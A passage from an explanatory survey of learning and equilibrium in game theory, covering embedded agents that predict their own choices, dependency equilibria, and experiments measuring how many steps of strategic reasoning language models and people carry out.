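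Neither theorem bounds how long convergence takes. More seriously, all the players must use the *same* reflective oracle, a requirement Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. There are many reflective oracles, and choosing one settles in advance how the players' expectations about each other fit together. Nachbar's conclusion that some coordination must come before learning therefore still seems right, though the coordination is now in the oracle instead of the priors. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that a shared oracle may be a reasonable model of members of a common culture, or of parts of a single mind.

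### Accurate prediction and common belief in rationality

Accurate prediction rules out some play that common belief in rationality allows. For example, players who predict each other accurately would not choose different options from each other in every round of the coordination game, because either would gain by switching. Players who learn to predict each other need much less insight into each other than Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for equilibrium require, because they learn from experience what to expect. In Kalai and Lehrer's model, each player might think the other is following a fixed habit, and they would still reach equilibrium.

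However, this is an equilibrium of the *repeated* game, and it can include actions that are dominated in a single round. Two players with grim triggers cooperate in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, although elimination in the one-round game leaves only defection. Each predicts the other correctly and would lose by defecting, as long as the next round counts at least half as much as the current one. Common belief in rationality, applied to the repeated game, also permits this cooperation because a grim trigger is a best response to itself.

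Always defecting is an equilibrium too, and the theorems do not imply that agents will reach one rather than the other. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that two agents using Thompson sampling need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that the result depends on their priors and on chance. In the earlier example, lowering the probability one player initially assigned to facing a grim trigger from 1/2 to 1/20 changed the outcome from permanent cooperation to permanent defection.

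## Agents that also predict their own choices

The theorems so far assume that a player's beliefs about the others are the same whichever strategy the player is considering. Row may be unsure whether Column will choose L or C, but Row uses the same probabilities to evaluate T, M and B. This assumption is less natural if Column is a copy of Row, or learned to play in the same way, because Row's choice is then evidence about Column's.

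### A dominated choice that survives

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, played once, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent faces a similar agent and thinks they will make the same choice with probability p. Its expected payoff is 3p if it cooperates and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, if it defects. Cooperating is better if p is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

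An agent that assigns a fixed probability q to the other cooperating expects 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting, so it always defects. An agent whose estimate of q depends on its own choice follows *evidential decision theory*, which evaluates each option by the expected payoff given that the agent chooses it. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the choice would bring about.

We can turn the evidential approach into a choice rule. A strategy is acceptable against a set B if it is best under some conditional beliefs, where the probabilities over B can depend on which strategy the player chooses. This rule rejects a strategy only if some alternative's worst payoff is higher than the strategy's best payoff. Cooperation is acceptable because its best payoff is 3 and defection's worst payoff is 1. Common belief that the agents follow the rule doesn't change this, since the rule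 permits both choices, and an agent can explain either one by the other agent's value of p.

The rule is also monotonic, because a larger B allows more conditional beliefs. By Apt and Zvesper's theorem, common belief in the rule therefore still leaves the same strategies as iterated elimination, provided we eliminate by this rule and not by strict dominance. But the result is much less informative. In the three-by-three game, where expected-utility maximisation leaves only (T, L), the evidential rule eliminates nothing.

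### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

A useful theory has to explain where the conditional beliefs come from. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) derives them from Bayesian learning by agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict.

An agent that also predicts its own choices is uncertain about which *universe* it lives in. A universe assigns a probability to every possible sequence of the agent's actions and percepts, which are the observations and rewards it receives. It therefore describes both the agent and its surroundings, including any other agents. The agent starts with a prior over universes and updates it by Bayes' rule after each percept and after each of its own actions. It uses these beliefs to predict what it will do next and what it will perceive next if it takes a given action. An *embedded best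 response* is a policy that maximises expected discounted reward according to the agent's predictions of what it will perceive.

This example is adapted from one in the paper. An agent in the prisoner's dilemma thinks that two universes are equally likely. In the first, it and the other agent each cooperate with probability 0.9, independently of each other. In the second, each cooperates with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the probability of the first universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the other agent cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, the other defects with probability 0.82. Because 0.82 is more than 5/7, the agent cooperates, with an expected payoff of 2.46 instead of the 1.72 it would expect from defecting.

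Kalai and Lehrer's players update only on what others do. With the same two hypotheses about the opponent, such a player would expect the opponent to cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever it did itself, so it would defect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the two kinds of agent behave identically if the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent.

An agent that plans perfectly doesn't need to forecast its own actions. Simpler agents plan a few steps ahead and assume that after that they will act as they predict. As they learn to predict their own planning, they effectively plan further ahead. But for any fixed number of steps, there are environments and priors for which the agent never reaches an embedded best response, even if its prior contains a grain of truth. Agents that gradually extend their planning horizon avoid this problem.

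### Embedded equilibria

A set of policies and beliefs is a *subjective embedded equilibrium* if it meets two conditions:

- Each policy is an embedded best response to that player's own beliefs.
- Each player's beliefs give every history the probability that the players' policies really give it.

Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma qualifies. Both players cooperate with certainty, so each needs a belief about what the other would do if it defected, an event with probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues define such beliefs as limits. If both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, then a player who defects is certain that the other does too, however small ε is. In the limit as ε goes to zero, each player expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and nothing they observe contradicts these expectations.

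An *embedded equilibrium* also requires players to evaluate such deviations using a shared distribution, which describes how the agents' policies might be related, for instance because a designer gave them the same program. If an action has positive probability under a player's actual policy, the player uses the true probabilities of the others' responses. Otherwise, the player uses the shared distribution. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, but some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium can.

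Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the other players' policies stay the same whatever one player does. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may be correlated, but a player who disobeys a recommendation still expects the others to follow theirs. Neither concept allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

In an embedded equilibrium, correlation between the players' choices affects only actions that a player never takes. If a player randomised between cooperating and defecting, the other's choice would be statistically independent of the result, and accurate beliefs would reflect this. The player would then do better by defecting, so they would not randomise. In the cooperative equilibrium, the player cooperates because of what they believe would happen if they defected, and they never test this belief because they never defect.

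Such beliefs can also support bad outcomes. In the coordination game with options 1 and 2, a mismatch gives both players a payoff of zero. Suppose one player chooses 1 and the other 2, and each believes that had they switched, the other would have too. Both expect zero from either option, so the mismatch is a subjective embedded equilibrium. Accurate prediction rules out this mismatch for ordinary players, but not for players who can hold any belief about how their choices are connected.

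### Dependency equilibria

According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already introduced an equilibrium based on conditional payoffs in 2003 to rationalise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint probability distribution over all the players' actions in which every action with positive probability maximises its player's expected payoff, conditional on taking that action.

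In a dependency equilibrium, unlike in an embedded equilibrium, the players' actual choices can be correlated. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players cooperate with probability 5/14, both defect with probability 5/14, and each of the two mismatches has probability 2/14. Whichever action a player takes, the other takes the same one with probability 5/7. Both actions therefore have a conditional expected payoff of 15/7, which makes this a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are also dependency equilibria if we again define the missing conditional payoffs as limits. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) shows that every Nash equilibrium of a two-by-two game is a dependency equilibrium under Spohn's definition, and notes that this does not hold under a slightly stricter definition.

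The prisoner's dilemma has many more dependency equilibria than Nash equilibria. A joint distribution over its four outcomes has three free parameters, and each player's indifference condition removes one, which leaves a curve of solutions. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, while its dependency equilibria lie in a high-dimensional space. The paper studies an intermediate concept, in which some of the players' choices must be independent given others.

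Spohn attributes the correlation to a common cause in the players' earlier interactions. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends his concept to games with private information. It attributes the correlation instead to similar decision algorithms facing similar situations, so the agents need not have interacted. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every dependency equilibrium corresponds to an embedded equilibrium in which the players first receive correlated private messages.

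### When learning leads to an embedded equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues' main theorem on repeated games extends Kalai and Lehrer's. It keeps their setting and requires three things of each player:

- The player's policy is an embedded best response to their beliefs.
- The player's prior contains a grain of truth about the universe, which includes the player's own policy.
- The prior gives every possible history and action positive probability, so that all the conditional forecasts exist.

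Then for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players' policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game, up to an error of ε in the beliefs. If the players also have the same beliefs about the universe, their play approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

The second requirement is more circular here than in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because changing an agent's prior can change its policy, and so change the universe the prior must contain. Meulemans and colleagues construct suitable priors using reflective oracles and a related device of their own. As before, all the agents must share an oracle, and no ordinary computer can run them.

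If the agents don't know how the game determines their rewards, the convergence result barely constrains their behavior. Any deterministic policies form a subjective embedded equilibrium under suitable beliefs, because each agent may be convinced that any other action would be disastrous. The same is true of ordinary Bayesian agents, but embedded agents can also hold such a belief by treating their own deviation as evidence that they live in a bad universe.

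### Two copies that don't know they are copies

One of the paper's examples shows how cooperation can develop. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so threats of future punishment can't influence them. Each assigns probability α to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that their policies are independent draws from the same prior over deterministic policies.

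Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made the moves seen so far. The agents cooperate if

α > m / (1 + m).

At the start, m is 1, so they cooperate immediately if α is more than 1/2. If α is 0.1, they defect until m falls below 1/9. Because they are copies, they always make the same move, and each matching move makes the copy hypothesis more likely. If the prior probabilities of defecting throughout the first one, two, three and four rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, they defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on.

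This happens only if m falls far enough. If the prior gives a total probability of at least 1/9 to policies that keep defecting against a defector, the agents never cooperate. Permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both consistent with the convergence theorem, and the prior determines which one occurs.

### Why short programs make agents seem similar

Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because of Occam's razor. Their agents use a *Solomonoff prior*, which gives a universe a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ if the shortest program that generates it is L bits long. If an agent's policy takes 100 bits to describe, a universe that also contains an unrelated 100-bit policy needs about 200 bits, while one that contains a second copy of the agent's policy needs only 100, plus a few to specify that the policy appears twice.

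They measure the similarity between a policy π and its environment ν by

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))],

where w is the prior probability. S is zero if the prior treats π and ν as independent, and it is roughly the number of bits saved by describing them together. They prove that a Solomonoff prior never treats all policies and environments as independent, whichever programming language we use to measure length, and that S can be arbitrarily large.

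Similarity can also make prediction easier. An agent's total expected prediction error is at most log(1/w), where w is the prior weight it gives the true universe. This is the same kind of bound as in Kalai and Lehrer's setting. In the 100-bit example, describing the two copies together halves the bound, apart from the few extra bits. But it is only an upper bound, and Meulemans and colleagues give cases where two priors with very different amounts of correlation make exactly the same forecasts.

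The theorem doesn't imply that α is large enough for cooperation. A copy has much more weight than any particular unrelated 100-bit policy, but there are very many unrelated policies. If encoding "use the same policy again" takes 10 bits, the copy may have only about a thousandth of their combined weight. "Always defect" is also a very short program, so a prior that favours short programs may keep m too high for the agents ever to cooperate.

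### Is the correlation a reason to cooperate?

Causal decision theorists, such as David Lewis, object that an agent's cooperation is evidence that the other agent will cooperate but does not influence the other's choice. Whatever the other agent does, defecting gives a higher payoff.

The two-universe example strengthens this objection. If the agent knew it was in the first universe, it would expect 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. In the second, it would expect 0.3 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. So it would defect if it knew it was in the first universe or knew it was in the second, but it cooperates because it doesn't know which one it is in. Meulemans and colleagues agree that the link between the actions is informational, not causal.

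They reply that causal decision theory treats a choice as an intervention from outside the system being modelled. This is appropriate if the agent is separate from the system, but an embedded agent's deliberation is part of its universe. Treating its choice as an outside intervention would discard evidence, make its predictions less accurate, and lead two copies to defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3. They also argue that the evidential approach is practical because it needs conditional probabilities, which today's large AI models learn.

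The argument from accuracy doesn't settle the dispute. A causal decision theorist can accept that an agent's copy will probably do the same as the agent, and still deny that this is a reason to cooperate. The two sides disagree about whether to compare the agent's possible actions while holding the copy's action fixed, or to compare the world in which both cooperate with the world in which both defect. The second comparison favours cooperation, but a causal decision theorist would say that the agent isn't choosing between those worlds.

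### Testing promises about rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the question of what reward an unchosen option would have given. Its agents face a long series of decisions. In each one, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and observes the actual reward. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those a computer can evaluate within a given time. Each hypothesis specifies a recommended option and a promised reward.

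The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it satisfies two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

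In one of the paper's examples, option A always pays 1/2. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same decision, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the logical facts, including its own choice, would face a contradiction, because the option it didn't choose would always be better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A. The hypothesis "choose A and get 1/2" is always correct, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 1/2. To earn what it estimates, the agent has to choose A almost every time. A hypothesis that predicts 0.9 from B fails every test, because B pays 0 when the agent chooses it.

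Learners with vanishing swap regret would reach the opposite conclusion about B, because they count the payoff an option would have given in rounds when they didn't choose it. This is also why they stop playing dominated strategies. Oesterheld and colleagues' agents judge an option only by its results when they choose it, much as an evidential agent does.

When two of these agents play each other, they can converge to any correlated pattern of play that is *individually rational*, meaning that each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting. The agents can therefore settle on mutual cooperation, on mutual defection, or on taking turns exploiting each other, which gives each an average of 2.5. They try to maximise only the current reward, so repeated-game strategies such as grim triggers don't explain the cooperation.

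Under this definition, cooperation can last only if the agents' experiments with defecting coincide often enough. Suppose both agents normally cooperate and estimate a reward of 3, and one tests a hypothesis that defecting yields slightly more. If the other agent always cooperated during the tests, defecting would yield 5 and the hypothesis would succeed. For the hypothesis to fail, the other agent must defect in about half of the test rounds or more. The theorem shows only that the experiments *can* coincide this often.

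### Trained agents that predict their co-players

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players got 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected, while a lone defector got 2 and the other player got −1. Several of the researchers behind the embedded-agent theory worked on the paper, and one of its two training methods is a practical approximation of that theory.

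In this method, Predictive Policy Improvement, a network learns to predict observations, rewards and actions, including the agent's own. It first trains on 200,000 games between random players. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds, then makes moves with higher simulated rewards slightly more likely than the network predicted. Each of 30 phases adds 20,000 games and retrains the network from scratch on all the games so far. The other method, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard form of reinforcement learning that doesn't explicitly predict the co-player.

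Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents. A simple opponent had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. Averaged over 10 random seeds, the results showed that the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods.

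The agents ended up in mutual defection instead when they trained only against other learners. The same happened when they trained against both learners and simple opponents but were told at the start which kind they faced and, if it was a simple one, its exact probabilities.

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by *extortion*, in which a player rewards the other for cooperating but keeps the larger share of the gains. To test this, they first trained agents only against the simple opponents. These agents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. They then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit this adaptability, earning about 0.9 per round with Predictive Policy Improvement and 1.25 with A2C. Finally, when two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.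 With A2C, though, some pairs later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

The agents' incentive to cooperate comes from the effect of their current move on the opponent's later moves, which a causal decision theorist would count too. The agents don't seem to be treating their own choices as evidence about what a similar agent will do. If they were, telling them that they faced another learner should have helped them cooperate, but it led them to defect. A2C agents also learned to cooperate without any model that predicts their own actions.

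Even so, the result differs from the prediction under common strong belief in rationality that both players always defect in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because that was long enough for networks of this size to behave roughly as if the game had no end.

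## How many steps of reasoning about others language models carry out

A large language model can write out its reasoning about an opponent before it chooses, so researchers can count the steps. In a typical chain, the model reasons that its opponent expects it to choose 70 and will therefore choose 68, so the model should choose 66. Experiments can't count the infinitely many levels of common belief in rationality, but they can measure how many steps a model takes. They can also help to tell whether it stops because it can't go further or because it doesn't expect its opponent to.

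### Depth of reasoning and order of rationality

Behavioural economists usually describe finite reasoning with *level-k* models. A level-0 player ignores the others and makes a default choice, known as the anchor. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on, so k is the player's depth of reasoning.

A first-order rational player chooses a best response to some belief about what the others will do. A second-order rational player also believes that the others are first-order rational, a third-order rational player also believes that the others are second-order rational, and so on. A player's order of rationality doesn't depend on an anchor, so a kth-order rational player may hold any belief about strategies that survive k − 1 rounds of elimination, whereas a depth-k player holds one specific belief.

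Suppose two players each name a number from 0 to 100, and each earns more the closer they are to two thirds of the other's number. If a level 0 player names 50, a level 1 player names 33.3, a level 2 player 22.2 and a level 3 player 14.8. Iterated elimination leaves the numbers from 0 to 66.7 after one round, 0 to 44.4 after two and 0 to 29.6 after three. Both 33.3 and 40 survive two rounds but not three, though 33.3 is the level 1 choice and 40 doesn't match any level.

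In *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, Liu and Ziegler (2025) point out that "level k" is ambiguous. A player might stop at k because they can't think any further, or because they believe their opponent stops earlier. Liu and Ziegler track the two separately and show that a player must reason about rationality to at least order k to behave as the classic level-k model predicts.

They also show how much the predictions depend on the anchor, which is what players expect from level 0. If we assume only that players expect their opponents to have lower levels than their own, and allow any anchor, a player of any level, however high, might choose any strategy that is a best response to some belief. An experimenter who doesn't know the anchor can therefore predict no more than first-order rationality implies.

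### Ring games and the human baseline

In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) measured people's order of rationality without assuming an anchor. Four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. The fourth player has a dominant strategy, so they need only first-order rationality to choose well. The third player has to predict the fourth's choice, the second has to predict the third's prediction, and the first needs fourth-order rationality.

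*Identifying high-order rationality*, a blog post about the experiment, gives an example of the payoffs for a player without a dominant strategy:

| Your choice | Neighbour chooses A | Neighbour chooses B | Neighbour chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| **B** | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| **C** | 0 | 16 | 16 |

You should choose A if A is dominant for your neighbour, and B if C is dominant for your neighbour. Someone who ignores the neighbour's payoffs has no reason to choose differently in the two cases. Kneeland applied this idea by having people play every position in two ring games that differed only in the fourth player's payoffs. The further from the fourth player someone could sit and still respond correctly to the change, the higher their order of rationality.

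Of Kneeland's subjects, 93% were at least first-order rational, 71% at least second-order, 44% at least third-order and 22% at least fourth-order.

These figures are lower bounds on ability, because someone who could reason further may not expect others to. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, therefore told people that they were playing against fully rational computers. People showed higher orders of rationality against the computers than against other people's choices. About 38% showed the same order in a ring game and a guessing game, 6 percentage points more than chance would produce.

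But Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Jin in which ability, rather than expectations, was the limit for around half of the second- and third-order players. In *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn that a game can affect the order of reasoning it is meant to measure. They found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in guessing games.

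### Ten depths in four games

Many experiments on language models use famous games, whose solutions the models have probably seen in training. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, raise this objection to earlier work, including a 2025 study by Jia and colleagues that used coordination and signalling games. They also object that players who reason to different depths can make the same choice. Suppose two negotiators must divide some items, and a level-0 negotiator claims one half. A level-1 negotiator claims the other half, and a level-2 negotiator claims the same half as the level-0 negotiator.

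Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed four games in which each depth leads to a different choice:

- In a modified 11–20 game, two players each request a number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A request exactly 2 below the other player's earns a bonus of 24, and one exactly 1 below earns 8. Starting from depth 0, the choices are 70, 68, 66 and so on, down to 50 at depth 10.
- In an all-pay auction, two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12. Both pay their bids, and a tie splits the prize. The choices are 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to 10.
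- In a Nash demand game, two players each demand between 1 and 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both receive what they asked for. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of its amount and the higher one earns nothing, as do equal demands. The choices are 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 11 at depth 9, then 9 at depth 10.
- In Ring 11–20, five players in a circle each request between 1 and 20. A request exactly 3 below the left neighbour's earns a bonus of 10, and one exactly 7 above the right neighbour's earns 3. The choices are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Depth 10 returns to 20, so Zhang and Sarkar left it out of this game's results.

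They tested four models against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct depth ran from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to work out the rest. The table gives the percentage of answers at exactly the correct depth:

| Game and information | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek v4 Pro |
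|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20, level described | 49.0 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| 11–20, past choices | 81.0 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 80.5 |
| All-pay auction, level described | 54.0 | 92.5 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| All-pay auction, past choices | 14.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| Nash demand, level described | 49.0 | 83.5 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| Nash demand, past choices | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Ring 11–20, level described | 41.1 | 86.0 | 71.1 | 86.7 |
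| Ring 11–20, past choices | 61.1 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 55.0 |

When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek were usually exactly right, although Gemma had trouble at depths 9 and 10. Sonnet was exactly right only about half the time, but it was within one level in at least 91% of trials in every game.

To find out why Sonnet fell short, Zhang and Sarkar had Claude Opus 4.8 extract the chain of choices from Sonnet's written reasoning. They checked whether each choice was a best response to the one before, and whether the chain had the right length. Sonnet's mistakes came from the length. Against a level-5 opponent in the 11–20 game, for example, the correct chain is 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60, which leads to a request of 58. A chain that stops at 62 leads to a request of 60, even though every step in it is correct.

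Sonnet typically fell one level short only at depths above 4. If it had got the first four depths right and all the others wrong, it would have scored 40% (44% in the ring game), close to its actual scores. But the prompt also changes at this point, because it describes opponents up to level 3 in words, such as "a deeply strategic thinker", and higher levels by number. Sonnet may have miscounted the numbered levels rather than reached a limit on how far it could reason. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

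A model could also get the right answer without reasoning through every level. In the first three games, the choices change by a constant amount up to depth 9, so a model could find the pattern after one step and multiply. This doesn't work in the ring game, where subtracting 3 each time gives 8 at depth 4, but the correct answer is 18. Qwen and DeepSeek scored about 86% in the ring game, so they can't have relied on this shortcut.

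High scores in these games do not imply a high order of rationality. In the 11–20 game, the best response to a request of 50 is 70, so the choices for depths 0 to 10 form a cycle, as in Bernheim's example. Each choice is a best response to another, so all of them survive elimination. A depth-1 request of 68 is therefore as compatible with common belief in rationality as a depth-10 request of 50. The same is true in the auction and the ring game.

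Nash demand is different. A demand of 20 never earns anything, so the first round of elimination removes it, along with very low demands. A demand of 19 earns something only against 20 or 1, so the second round removes it. Elimination continues this way down to 13. A player who demands 13 therefore chooses a strategy that survives exactly seven rounds, which matches its depth of 7.

### Working out an opponent's depth from past choices

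Zhang and Sarkar conclude that the models were much worse at inferring an opponent's depth than at using a description of it. Their scoring probably exaggerates the difference. They generated the opponent's past choices with random errors, but counted an answer as correct only if it was the best response to an opponent who made no errors. A different answer can earn more against the opponent who made those errors.

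Under the formula that Zhang and Sarkar used to generate the clearest records, a level-5 opponent in the auction bids 5 about 63% of the time, 6 about 23% and 7 about 9%. Against this opponent, the supposedly correct bid of 6 earns 3.0 on average, but a bid of 7 earns 3.9. This could explain why the models were within one level in 78 to 90% of auction trials but exactly right in only 10 to 18%.

The gap is larger in Nash demand. A level-2 opponent demands 18 in fewer than half of games, and usually demands a little less in the rest. The answer marked correct is 17, which earns about 5.8 on average, while 14 earns about 10, so a model that predicted perfectly how often the opponent makes each demand and maximised its own average payoff would be marked wrong.

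Even in the 11–20 game, where scores were high, some answers counted as mistakes look sensible. Against level-9 opponents, who most often request 52, the answer counted as correct is 50, but the models requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 choice, though they note that the models identified the opponent almost exactly. By the same formula, requesting 50 earns about 68 on average, less than the guaranteed 70 from requesting 70.

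Accuracy fell further when the records were noisier. The models did better in trials where they wrote that the opponent was reasoning about their choice. Qwen, for instance, was right in 30% of these trials and 12% of the others. This doesn't prove that such statements improved the answers, because the models may have made them more often in easier trials.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 was more successful at inferring its opponent's depth of reasoning. It played 40-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with the options labelled with neutral letters, against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. As the program's level rose, GPT-5's scores rose, people's fell slightly, and a DeepSeek model's fell much more.

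Sohail and colleagues fitted a statistical model to choices in rock-paper-scissors to estimate what each player thought of its opponent. GPT-5 mostly played one level above the program it faced, while people did so reliably only against level 0. The evidence is indirect, because best responses repeat after three steps, so a single choice can't distinguish depth 0 from depth 3. GPT-5 could also see the result of every round and correct itself, whereas Zhang and Sarkar's models had one attempt.

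### What models expect of their opponents

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, kept the game the same and changed the description of the opponents. In this game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Kim gave 28 models three versions of the prompt, in which they faced humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times. These are some of the median guesses:

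| Model | Humans | Other AI models | "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classified 21 of the models as distinguishing clearly between humans and AI. Twelve of these, including GPT-5, had a median guess of 0 against both kinds of AI opponent. Most of the seven models that Kim didn't classify this way were older or smaller.

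GPT-5's guesses against other models show that it can reason to the equilibrium at 0, so its higher guess against humans reflects what it expects of them. We might have concluded from its guesses against humans alone that it reasons only to about depth 2. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first-round guesses in Rosemarie Nagel's original experiment clustered near 37, which would make the best guess about 25. GPT-5's expectation was therefore reasonable, though it slightly overestimated how far people reason.

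Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness, partly because the models tended to guess lowest against "AI models like you". But the difference between the two kinds of AI opponent was small, averaging about 1 point among the 21 models, and only 8 had a lower median guess against "AI models like you" than against the other kind. A model could also take "like you" to mean that its opponents play well. If it were reasoning about exact copies that all made the same guess, as in the examples of agents that predict themselves, any guess would tie, so 0 would have no advantage. Kim notes that the results come from one task and may depend on the wording of the prompt.

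The models may also have memorized the textbook answer, 0. A guess of 0 could then come from expecting other models to have memorized it too, rather than from a long chain of reasoning.

Other experiments don't separate a model's reasoning ability from its beliefs about the other players. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has copies of a model play the same kind of guessing game against each other, and scores the model higher the closer the copies come to equilibrium. A model that correctly predicts that its copies will guess high therefore gets a low score for a sensible choice.

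Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, estimated the reasoning depth of six older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, from their choices in 15 games. With the basic prompt, which included no record of earlier rounds, the average estimates were between about 0.4 and 1.2, and they hardly changed when the opponent changed. They interpret this as evidence that a model's depth is stable. But this prompt didn't identify the opponent, so a model had nothing to adapt to. It also required an answer with only a number, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning. When the prompt included the results of earlier rounds, the estimates rose for all six models.

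In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a three-player version of the guessing game against two even older models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Both models guessed 50, which shows no steps of reasoning about the other players.

Teo's experiment suggests that some models don't revise their expectations during a game. It used Qwen 2.5 models, an older family, in a repeated game where each player can contribute to a shared pot. People typically start by contributing about half their money and then contribute less as they see what others do. The models kept their contributions level or raised them, and still contributed in the last round, when keeping the money is clearly best for a selfish player. Teo concludes that the models recall a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game. They might instead have been trained to be cooperative,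 which would produce similar behaviour whatever their depth of reasoning. GPT-5's results in rock-paper-scissors show that the pattern doesn't hold for all models.

Asking models what they expect isn't always reliable. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical tools to predict hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's strategy, from the internal activity of three open-weight models. These estimates were usually more accurate than the models' own stated beliefs, but they became less accurate when an inference took several steps. The models also often failed to act on this information. Choosing the best response to the estimates would have raised their payoffs in about 95% of games.

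Zhang and Sarkar, by contrast, found that models' choices nearly always matched their stated beliefs when the researchers described the opponent's level to them. One likely reason is that these models reasoned at length before choosing, while Sobotka and colleagues asked for a single letter in at least one of their games. Sohail and colleagues tested a game where an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to inspect. Asking GPT-4.1 to predict its opponent before choosing raised its average score from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people's. So a model may be able to reason about its opponent but not do so unless the prompt asks it to.

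### From finite depth to common belief

Choosing a strategy that elimination removes can be stronger evidence about common belief than choosing one that survives. If a player who understands the payoffs chooses a strategy removed in the third round, the player is not third-order rational in that game, and so doesn't combine rationality with common belief in it. *Identifying high-order rationality* uses this reasoning to conclude that at most 22% of Kneeland's subjects could satisfy common knowledge of rationality. Similarly, when GPT-5 guesses a number around 22 against humans, it evidently doesn't expect everyone to reason all the way to 0.

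A correct choice is compatible with common belief in rationality but never establishes it, because someone who passes a test of tenth-order rationality might fail a test of the eleventh. When Zhang and Sarkar describe the opponent's level in their prompts, they aren't testing for common belief, because they tell the model that the opponent stops at level 9 or below. Accurate answers to these prompts show that the model can respond to an opponent who reasons to a limited depth, which is a different skill from expecting unlimited reasoning.

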